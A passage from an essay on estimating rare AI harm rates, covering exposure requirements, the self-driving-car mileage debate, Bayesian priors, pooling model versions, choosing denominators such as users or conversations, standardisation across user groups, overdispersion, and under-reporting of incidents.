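This exposure is a minimum, and a system that is only slightly better than λ₀ will usually fail the test. If the true rate is half of λ₀, the expected count is 1.5 and the chance of seeing no events is 22%. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about one-thirteenth of λ₀. A study can allow one event if the exposure rises to 4.74 / λ₀, or ten if it rises to 16.96 / λ₀. The analyst should fix the allowed number in advance, because someone who extends the study after every bad result will eventually pass some systems that should have failed.

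Measuring a rate takes far more exposure than putting a limit on it. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is √n, so the 95% interval extends about 1.96 / √n on each side of the estimate, as a fraction of it. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events

for a precision of ±20%. Precision of ±10% takes four times as many events, about 384. The formula relies on a normal approximation, but with 96 events the exact interval is −19% to +22%, so the approximation does little damage.

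Now consider a serious harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, on a service that handles 100 million conversations a month.

| Aim | Every harm detected | 5% of harms detected |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, with no recorded events | 30 million conversations (9 days) | 600 million (6 months) |
| Measure a rate of 1 in 10 million to within 20% | 960 million (about 10 months) | 19.2 billion (16 years) |

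The times in the first row give the minimum exposure. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, the company has a 5% chance of seeing no events over that exposure, as intended.

Ignoring poor detection can also make a system look safer than it is. Over one month, about 10 of these harms occur. If the company detects 5% of them, it expects to record 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that it records none. If it records none and applies the rule of three to the full 100 million conversations, it gets an upper limit of 0.3 per 10 million, less than a third of the true rate. The correct limit is 3 / (100 million × 0.05), or 6 per 10 million. If the detection probability might be as low as 2%, the limit should be 15 per 10 million.

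### Kalra and Paddock's miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

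without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo, now the best-known robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020.

A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, calculated by the exact method. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

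Showing an improvement over human drivers is even harder. If H is the human death rate and λ the true rate of the fleet, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

E = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet that is 20% safer than humans would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show it. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but the study would then miss the improvement half the time. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take far more miles to show. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving.

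Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes 3.9 million miles if the fleet causes no injuries, and showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million. This makes injuries a much more practical measure than deaths, although Kalra and Paddock warn that perhaps a quarter of injuries go unreported. They also treat the human rate as exactly known, but it is an estimate and it changes over time. The death rate in 1994 was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

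Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that the normal approximation is inaccurate for low crash counts, and recalculates the required distances with an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes. Young finds that fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles to show a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. A fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

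Young is right about the approximation, but it explains little of the gap. There would be about 99 deaths in the 11-billion-mile study, enough for the normal approximation to work well. Young's distances are shorter mainly because a fleet with very few fatal crashes is likely to be far more than 20% safer than human drivers. With the exact limits above and the American death rate, a fleet with ten deaths would need about 1.6 billion miles to show that it was safer than human drivers, and its observed death rate would then be 41% lower than theirs.

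The same formula applies to chatbots. Suppose an old model causes harm once in 10 million conversations, and its replacement does so 20% less often. Even if the company knows the old rate exactly and detects every harm, it needs about 1.2 billion conversations with the new model to show the improvement. If it detects only 5% of harms, it needs about 25 billion.

### Prior confidence in the design

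Kalra and Paddock calculated their distances as if driving were the only evidence of a car's safety. Developers always have other reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines those reasons with the driving record, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate, and with few or no failures the answer depends heavily on that prior. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for two simpler judgements. The first is how confident they are, before road testing, that the car meets its engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The second is the lowest rate any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit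 these judgements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

If no deaths occur, the least favourable prior is simple. It places all the confidence on a car that only just meets the goal, and all the doubt on a car that is only just worse than a human driver, since that is the unsafe car that is hardest to rule out. Call the prior confidence q, the human death rate H and the goal G. To reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes

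E = ln(19 × (1 − q) / q) / (H − G).

With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated with the classical method. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. The two methods agree when prior confidence is about 50%, and at 95% the formula requires no driving.

So in the 69-million-mile case, most of the confidence comes from before the test, and the driving only raises it from 90% to 95%. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) acknowledges that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence an assessor could have had beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove. But the method at least makes the assessor state that earlier confidence openly, so others can challenge it.

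To justify the 90% figure, Zhao and colleagues would start with how many of the earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification proved free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulations without failures can add to this evidence. The researchers put most weight on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods if they don't rely on machine learning. A company's general belief that its engineers are careful would not be enough.

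This standard is hard to meet for a chatbot. The natural track record would be how often each earlier model that passed similar tests before release went on to cause serious harm. Those rates are mostly unknown, so for now a figure like 90% would be hard to defend.

The prior also has less influence once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths and 90% prior confidence in the same goal. The fleet would have to drive 79 billion miles to show that its death rate is at least 20% below the human rate, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's method. The deaths are strong evidence that the car is not 100 times safer than a human, and the assessor had given no reason to believe in any rate between that goal and the human rate. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, either.

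A poor record of failures can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, an assessment can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A company has the same problem if it logs every unwanted chatbot reply as a "failure" without recording whether the reply was rude or dangerous.

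### Trading users for months

An observatory with twice the area needs half the time to reach a given exposure. A chatbot's exposure is the number of users × conversations per user per month × months, so doubling the users has the same effect on exposure as doubling the months. If the rate is constant, either change also gives the same information about it.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, used this trade-off to criticise Kalra and Paddock. Their figure of 400 years for a precise death rate assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the road in large numbers, which someone has to decide before 100,000 cars are driving.

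A popular chatbot can collect 30 million conversations within days of its release. If its rate of serious harm is 1 in 100,000, those conversations will include about 300 harms. A gradual release reduces this risk. If every harm would be detected and none occurs in the first 300,000 conversations, the company can rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 and open the service to more people. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar method for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment must provide the confidence needed for the next.

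More users can't replace more time when harm builds up slowly. A million people who use a chatbot for one month provide about as many user-months as 83,000 people who use it for a year. But if some users become dangerously dependent on it only after six months, the first group will contain no such cases. New users may also differ from early ones, which would change the rate as the service grows.

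The more common problem is that the system itself changes, because AI companies often replace their models within months. If the company with 100 million conversations a month replaces its model every four months, each version will cause about 40 cases of a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If the company detects all of them, the 95% interval runs from about 29% below the estimate to 36% above it. If it detects 5%, it will typically record 2 cases per version, and the upper end of the interval will be about 30 times the lower end. Analysts may then want to combine versions to get a larger count.

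### Pooling model versions

Pooling means adding up the events from several versions and dividing by their total exposure. The result is always a valid description of the past. If a company's chatbots caused 9 injuries in 100 million conversations last year, the average rate was 0.9 per 10 million, however many models were involved. But that average may not apply to the current model.

Suppose that version A caused 8 of the injuries in its 50 million conversations, and version B caused 1 in the next 50 million.

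| | Injuries | Conversations | Rate per 10 million | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 8 | 50 million | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| Version B | 1 | 50 million | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 |
| Pooled | 9 | 100 million | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.7 |

The pooled rate understates how harmful A was and probably overstates how harmful B is, which people are still using. If B had been the more harmful version, pooling would have understated a current danger.

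An analyst can check whether two versions plausibly share one rate. If they do, and their exposures are equal, each injury is as likely to fall under A as under B. Nine injuries would then split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so such a split is a fairly good reason not to pool the versions. But this test is weak when counts are small. If A had caused 3 injuries and B none, a split that uneven would happen 25% of the time by chance, even though the real rates might differ enormously. To justify pooling, the analyst therefore needs some reason to expect similar rates, such as that the update changed only the app's layout, as well as a failure to find a difference.

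Pooling is most misleading when it applies older versions' clean record to a new model. Suppose four versions have handled 200 million conversations with no detected harm, and a fifth has handled 10 million, also with none. Assuming full detection, the pooled upper limit is 0.14 per 10 million, while the fifth version's own limit is 3 per 10 million, about 21 times higher. Using the pooled limit for the fifth version assumes that it is like the earlier ones. Updates can make that assumption badly wrong, as xAI's change to Grok's filters did in July 2025.

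An assessor can give an old version's record partial weight when judging a new version. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a new version of a car by including the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80%, about 170 million.

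The last figure looks odd because the old version needed only 69 million miles to begin with. The difference arises because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief about the new one, that it is probably no worse than the old. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the miles that the new one needs. If the old version has driven so far without a death that it must be exceptionally safe, the worst-case prior gives more weight to the possibility that the update made the system less safe.

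*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much old evidence can be worth. A self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about the same gain as 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous.

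The ratio of roughly eight old scenarios to one new one depends on the assumptions, so it doesn't apply generally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also changed only the season, not the car's software. A newly trained chatbot can differ from its predecessor in ways that are harder to foresee than the weather, so conversations with the predecessor should probably count for less.

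## Choosing the denominator for an AI system, and correcting for uneven use

Most of the calculations so far have measured a chatbot's exposure in conversations. An analyst could instead divide by users, messages, tasks that an AI agent carries out, decisions that people make with AI help, or only the conversations in which the harm is possible. The Pierre Auger Observatory has an easier choice, because cosmic rays fall evenly on every square kilometre of its array. People use AI systems very unevenly, so changing the denominator can change a rate by a large factor and even reverse the ranking of two products.

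### Who holds the usage figures

| Denominator | Who can count it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The company; market research firms estimate it | Totals for some products |
| Conversations | The company | Rarely anything |
| Messages | The company | Occasional totals, and shares by topic |
| Agent tasks | The company, or the customer running the agent | Users of some agents, but rarely tasks |
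| AI-assisted decisions | The hospital, police force or other organisation using the system | Scattered counts |
| Conversations in which the harm is possible | The company, after sorting its logs | Occasional percentages |

The number of users is the easiest figure to find. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of people may be smaller. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI and academic researchers explained in a 2025 study that the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts would count twice, as would someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

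Companies also count users over different periods. OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google and Meta report monthly users, which include people who open the app only once a month. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' figures with estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that applies one method to every app. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for its chatbot Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Dividing by Sensor Tower's figure would make any harm rate per user 36% higher. Anthropic publishes no total for its chatbot Claude, so outsiders must rely on estimates such as Sensor Tower's 245 million.

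The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use a product. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With just over 700 million weekly users, that is about 25 messages per user per week. The average has probably risen since. In an OpenAI study of business customers, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), requests per active user grew by a factor of 1.4 between April and November 2026. If the harm per request had stayed constant, the harm per user would have risen by 40%.

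On its Signals data page, OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and gives the share of messages by age group and topic. A ranking shows that people in one country use ChatGPT more than people in another, but not how much more, so it can't serve as a denominator. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), Signals also covers only individual plans, so it leaves out business customers.

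Figures for AI agents are harder to use. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that its coding agent Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, and that its API, through which other software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. Neither figure is a number of tasks, and tasks have no standard size. If a developer splits each job into ten smaller tasks, the rate of harm per task falls tenfold even though the total harm is unchanged. Dividing by tokens has the same weakness. If longer reasoning doubles the tokens a model uses for the same work, the model appears half as harmful.

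When people make decisions with AI help, the organisation using the system often holds the denominator, if anyone does. For wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition match, the natural denominator is the number of police searches. Mengesha and colleagues found that seven US federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but they found no systematic count for state and local police, who run most searches. They instead estimated the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology, which rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. If all police searches also doubled and wrongful arrests rose by half, the rate per jurisdiction using the technology would rise by about 40%, but the rate per search would fall by a quarter.

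The ideal denominator seems to be the number of conversations in which the harm is possible, though someone has to decide which ones those are. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 use AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. A chatbot could plausibly make a suicidal person worse in either kind of conversation, and the second percentage is more than 200 times the first, although they are shares of different populations.

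### One count, several rates

Suppose that in one month a general assistant causes 20 serious harms and a companion app, which people use mainly for friendship, causes 12. The exposures in brackets are hypothetical.

| Rate | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Per million users | 2 (10 million users) | 6 (2 million users) |
| Per 10 million conversations | 2 (100 million conversations) | 1.5 (80 million conversations) |
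| Per 100 million messages | 5 (400 million messages) | 0.5 (2.4 billion messages) |
| Per 100,000 crisis conversations | 10 (200,000 crisis conversations) | 3 (400,000 crisis conversations) |

The companion app is three times as harmful per user and one-tenth as harmful per message. Both rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. A parent deciding whether a child should use the app needs something close to the rate per user, because it includes the effect of heavy use. If most of the harms come from suicidal crises, an engineer comparing how the two models respond would learn more from the last row.

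A reasonable rule is to choose a unit of use so that each one adds about the same chance of harm. For dangerous advice about medicines, the unit is probably a conversation about health. For emotional dependence, which builds up slowly, it is closer to a month of use by one person. For an agent that might delete a customer's files, it could be a session in which the agent has permission to delete files.

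This rule also makes it harder for a company to lower its harm rate by adding harmless use. If an assistant starts to summarise every email automatically and each summary counts as a conversation, the rate of harm per conversation will fall sharply, but the rate per health conversation won't change.

### Groups with different rates

Even a well-chosen denominator covers people at very different risk. It would be natural to expect this to make the total count more erratic than the Poisson distribution allows, but it doesn't if the harms are independent. Each person's count then follows a Poisson distribution with its own mean, and the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If user i has rate λᵢ and exposure Eᵢ, the expected total is

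μ = Σ λᵢEᵢ,

and the exact interval from the previous section still applies to it.

Uneven risk does affect the meaning of the pooled rate, Σ λᵢEᵢ / Σ Eᵢ. This rate is an average weighted by use, so it changes with the mix of use even if every λᵢ stays the same.

Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, each handle 50 million conversations. About 10% of X's conversations are with people in crisis, compared with 2% of Y's. Crisis and ordinary conversations are two strata, meaning that the analyst treats all conversations within each group as having the same rate of harm. Each chatbot causes 50 harms per million crisis conversations and 1 per million ordinary ones.

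| | Crisis conversations | Ordinary conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 250 harms in 5 million | 45 harms in 45 million | 295 harms, or 5.9 per million |
| Chatbot Y | 50 harms in 1 million | 49 harms in 49 million | 99 harms, or 1.98 per million |

Chatbot X's pooled rate is three times the other chatbot's, although the two behave identically with any given kind of user. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so an analyst with only the totals would confidently but wrongly conclude that the models behave differently.

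To correct for this, the analyst gives both chatbots the same mix. If w is the share of conversations in each stratum of the common mix, the reweighted rate is

λ(reweighted) = Σ w × λ(stratum).

Together the chatbots handled 6 million crisis conversations out of 100 million, so a natural mix to apply to both is 6% crisis and 94% ordinary. Both then have a rate of 0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 1 = 3.94 harms per million conversations. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. The Auger physicists handled a similar imbalance by calculating the exposure of each band of sky separately, and Waymo reweights human crash rates to match the streets where its cars drive.

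The same problem arises when one product's users change over time. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so other requests rose from 48.4% to 67.8%. If a type of harm arises only in requests unrelated to work, its rate per request would have risen by 40% with no change in the model.

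A drawback of reweighting is that the choice of mix can decide which product looks safer. Suppose a third chatbot causes 30 harms per million crisis conversations and 2 per million ordinary ones, so it is better than chatbot X in a crisis and worse otherwise. If 10% of conversations involve a crisis, its overall rate is 4.8 per million, compared with 5.9 for X. If 2% do, its rate is 2.56, compared with 1.98 for X. When the ranking depends on the mix, the analyst should also publish the stratum rates so that readers can apply their own mix.

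Small strata also make the result unstable. If chatbot Y had handled only 1 million conversations, 20,000 of them would have been crisis conversations, with one expected harm among them. Its reweighted rate would be about 1, 4 or 7 per million if the actual count was zero, one or two, and all three counts are quite likely. Dividing users by age, country and topic soon produces so many strata that most contain no harms.

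The pooled rate is still useful because it measures how much harm each product causes among its actual users, while the reweighted rate compares how the models respond to similar users. If chatbot X attracts people in crisis because its maker advertises it as a therapist, the 295 harms are real and the maker should probably answer for them.

### Harms that arrive together

Unlike differences between independent users, clustering makes the total count vary more, as in the earlier example of harms that arrive ten at a time. When the clusters come from single users who each receive many harmful replies, counting harmed people instead of replies largely removes this extra variation.

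A faulty update is harder to deal with because it raises the rate for everyone at once. One way to model it is to multiply the expected count μ by a random factor G, which is the same for all users in a given month. G averages 1 and has a variance of 1/k. Once G is known, the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean μG. The overall variance adds the usual Poisson variance, which averages μ, to the variance of μG, which is μ²/k:

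variance = μ + μ²/k.

If G follows a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities, the count follows a negative binomial distribution. Events cluster more heavily as k gets smaller, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as k gets very large. Statisticians call the variance beyond that of a Poisson count overdispersion. With an expected count of 100 and k = 10, the variance is 1,100 and the standard deviation is 33, compared with 10 for a Poisson count.

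The standard deviation, as a fraction of the expected count, is √(1/μ + 1/k). More users increase μ but don't affect k, because the same update reaches all of them. In this example, ten times as many users would reduce the relative standard deviation only from 33% to 32%. Ten times as many months would reduce it to about 10%, if each month brought an independent factor. Doubling the users is therefore equivalent to doubling the months, as described earlier, only when no shared fault affects everyone. A company that releases a chatbot to a billion people on one day can quickly measure the rate for that version, but it learns little about how much the next update might change it.

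A company has to estimate k from variation between months or versions, and the estimate will be imprecise if it has only a few of either. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied monthly counts from the AI Incident Database for self-driving cars and for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people. The variance of the counts was 12 to 14 times the mean, so they rejected the Poisson distribution in favour of the negative binomial.

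Much of that excess may come from trends rather than clusters, at least for deepfakes. When the researchers fitted a Poisson model that allowed for growth over time, media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the remaining variance was 1.85 times what the model predicted. A Poisson interval would then need a moderate correction, widening by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 1.85). An analyst who calculated k from the raw counts would mistake steady growth for random bursts. Clusters in this database also partly reflect journalists' interest, since one famous deepfake can prompt reporters to look for others.

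### Building a denominator from public data

Analysts outside the companies usually have to estimate the exposure from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues describe a procedure for doing this and apply it to chatbots and self-harm. Their fixed form of question mentioned earlier, called SORT, combines a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure. In the self-harm case, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

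The researchers then grade the evidence for the harm and for the exposure separately, in four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports to a regulator. In tier 2 the analyst combines several partial sources, and in tier 3 experts supply a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree, the evidence is tier 4 and the analyst must not give an estimate. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result.

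Both estimates in the self-harm case are tier 2. The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were American. To cover all chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million US weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end. They then applied OpenAI's percentage for suicidal conversations to every month, which gave the totals mentioned earlier of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

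To estimate the harm, they multiplied the number of conversations each month by OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's default model. They used 20% for August and September 2025, between the 60% and 8% of undesired replies mentioned earlier. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The researchers call this combination of growing exposure and falling harm per conversation "Mitigating". If harm per conversation had also risen, they would have called it "Escalating". They use "Concentrating" when exposure falls but harm per unit of exposure rises, and "Receding" when both fall.

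To allow for error, they assumed that each harm figure was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. They drew many random sets of values from these ranges and classified 58.6% of the sets as "Mitigating", 9.8% as "Escalating" and 31.6% as "Unclassifiable".

In a recalculation from the published inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of the random draws and rises by that much in 14%. The researchers treat only the difference between these two figures, about 69%, as classifiable, and divide it between the labels in proportion to the two figures. The resulting 58.6% is a cautious way to report a disputed direction, but it isn't the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

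Their method also places the uncertainty in the wrong inputs. The researchers drew the errors in harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's scores. If their number of conversations is twice the true figure in both years, their estimate of harm doubles too, and dividing harm by conversations cancels the error. Harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the scores.

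This is fortunate, because the exposure is probably too high. The estimate of 243 million weekly US users is almost as large as the number of US adults who use the internet, which Mengesha and colleagues put at 249 million in another case study. Some of the 243 million are teenagers, but people who use several chatbots are probably counted more than once.

Applying ChatGPT's results to every chatbot is the less serious of the two weaknesses in the scores, because the rate would have fallen even if no other chatbot had improved. Suppose ChatGPT handled 60% of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots still failed in 60 out of 100. The combined rate would be 44 per 100, down from 60 the year before. It would also have fallen if the other chatbots had stayed at any other constant rate, because ChatGPT improved so much.

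OpenAI's use of deliberately difficult conversations is a more serious problem, because a model that improves a lot on these might improve only a little in ordinary use. If the failure rate in real conversations had gone from 5% to 4%, harm per conversation would have fallen by only a fifth, and the number of bad conversations would have risen by a factor of 2.4. If the new model had been no better with ordinary users, harm per conversation would not have fallen at all. Mengesha and colleagues also note that models can get worse over long conversations and that some users choose an older model than the default. The 58.6% doesn't account for any of this uncertainty, and more accurate user counts wouldn't reduce it.

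Comparing whole years also hides a fall in late 2025. The researchers' own inputs give about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024, about five times as many in July 2025, and 29,000 in December 2025. The last figure is slightly lower than the first, even though exposure had grown sevenfold. The yearly totals of harm rose, but on these figures harm was no longer rising by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

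They also searched incident databases to estimate a minimum number of cases. In the AI Incident Database, an automated search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statistic on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. A rate calculated from this total would mix different units, counting injured people together with users who had only expressed suicidal thoughts.

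### GitHub stars as exposure for deepfakes

Deliberate misuse leaves even less to count, since attackers don't publish how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues considered investment scams that use deepfakes. US complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of Americans online is easy to find but has barely changed for years, so the rate per internet user rose almost as much. If the number of attempted scams had doubled, the rate per attempt would have fallen. The researchers had no reliable count of attempts and left the case unclassified.

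Abraham, Chen and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025. As a proxy, they used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars, halving each star's weight every 24 months because old tools become obsolete.

Their model predicts the monthly number of incidents from the stars, a steady trend over time, a curve that lets the trend accelerate, and Google searches for "deepfake". It assumes that doubling the stars doubles the expected incidents if everything else stays the same. The researchers then compare the real count with the prediction and describe any excess as a sign of higher risk.

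| Period | Incidents per month | Risk score (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

Incidents doubled to the highest level in the data, while the risk score fell almost to average. Abraham, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the growing availability of deepfake tools. They do not settle whether the risk had really returned to normal or the denominator had grown faster than the number of incidents.

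There is little reason to expect stars to be proportional to the number of deepfakes. One person who stars a program may never run it, another may make thousands of images with it, and someone who uses a commercial app adds no stars. If people made ten times as many deepfakes while the number of stars doubled, incidents per star would rise fivefold even if each deepfake was no more likely to cause harm. If programmers starred a fashionable new tool but didn't use it, the risk would appear to fall.

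Another problem, which better exposure data would not fix, is that the model's prediction includes an accelerating trend fitted to the incidents themselves. A risk score near zero therefore means that the count was close to the fitted curve, which could happen while incidents per star were rising quickly.

The researchers tested some of their choices and found a jump from low to persistently higher risk whether a star lost half its weight in 6, 12 or 24 months. The date of the jump varied, falling in February 2022 with the two shorter periods and September 2021 with the longest, while the main analysis put it in March 2022. The broad finding is believable, but the raw counts already support it, with 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The researchers used stars to find out whether harm had grown faster than use, but stars can't show this.

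An analyst could check a proxy like this by comparing it with real usage, such as the number of images made with a few popular deepfake apps. If the two didn't rise and fall together, the proxy would be no use as a denominator. For common harms, a survey may avoid the need for a proxy. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, which are now widespread enough to detect in the general population. If 20 out of 2,000 randomly chosen people say that someone made such an image of them in the past year, the estimated rate is 1% a year. The denominator is the number of people who answered, so the estimate doesn't depend on knowing how many deepfakes exist.

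## Estimating how many harms go unreported

An accurate denominator is of little use if most harms are never counted. Someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam may tell nobody, and a doctor who treats an overdose may never learn that a chatbot suggested the dose. The detection probability ε is meant to account for these missing cases, but an analyst can't work it out from the count alone.

### Why more data doesn't help

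Suppose the number of harms follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, and a database records each harm independently with probability ε. To find the chance of n recorded harms, an analyst adds up the cases with n recorded and m missed, for every possible m:

P(n) = Σ [(λE)ⁿ⁺ᵐ · e^(−λE) / (n+m)!] × [(n+m)! / (n! m!)] × εⁿ (1−ε)ᵐ

The factor (n+m)! cancels, and the terms in m add up to e^(λE(1−ε)). This leaves

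P(n) = (λEε)ⁿ · e^(−λEε) / n!

The recorded count is therefore also Poisson, with mean λEε. The rate λ and the detection probability ε appear only as a product, so we can't estimate them separately from the count alone. For example, a rate of 1 per million with 40% detection gives every possible count the same probability as a rate of 4 per million with 10% detection.

A count that looks Poisson can also be badly incomplete, because a Poisson series that has lost 95% of its events still looks Poisson. When Abraham and colleagues sorted self-driving incidents by the date they happened, the variance of the monthly counts was 1.2 times the mean, close to the Poisson value of 1. The higher ratio mentioned earlier, 12 to 14, seems to come from sorting by the date of the news reports.

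More exposure makes this problem harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 harms per million conversations, and a database records 10% of them, but the analyst believes it records half. After 100 million conversations, the database has about 100 entries, and the analyst estimates 2 harms per million with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.4. After 10 billion conversations, the interval narrows to 1.96 to 2.04, which makes the estimate look precise even though it is still a fifth of the true rate.

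The analyst needs a separate measurement of ε, and its uncertainty carries over to the rate. For small errors, and ignoring background,

(relative error of the rate)² ≈ 1/n + (relative error of ε)².

If the analyst knows ε only to within 28%, the error in the rate is about 30% with 100 recorded harms and 28% with 10,000.

### News stories and compulsory crash reports

California provides a rare chance to compare a news-based count with a more complete one. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database.

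The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Shifting the database series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used a set of rules to sort each month into one of six phases, from no incidents to a persistently high level. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

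κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

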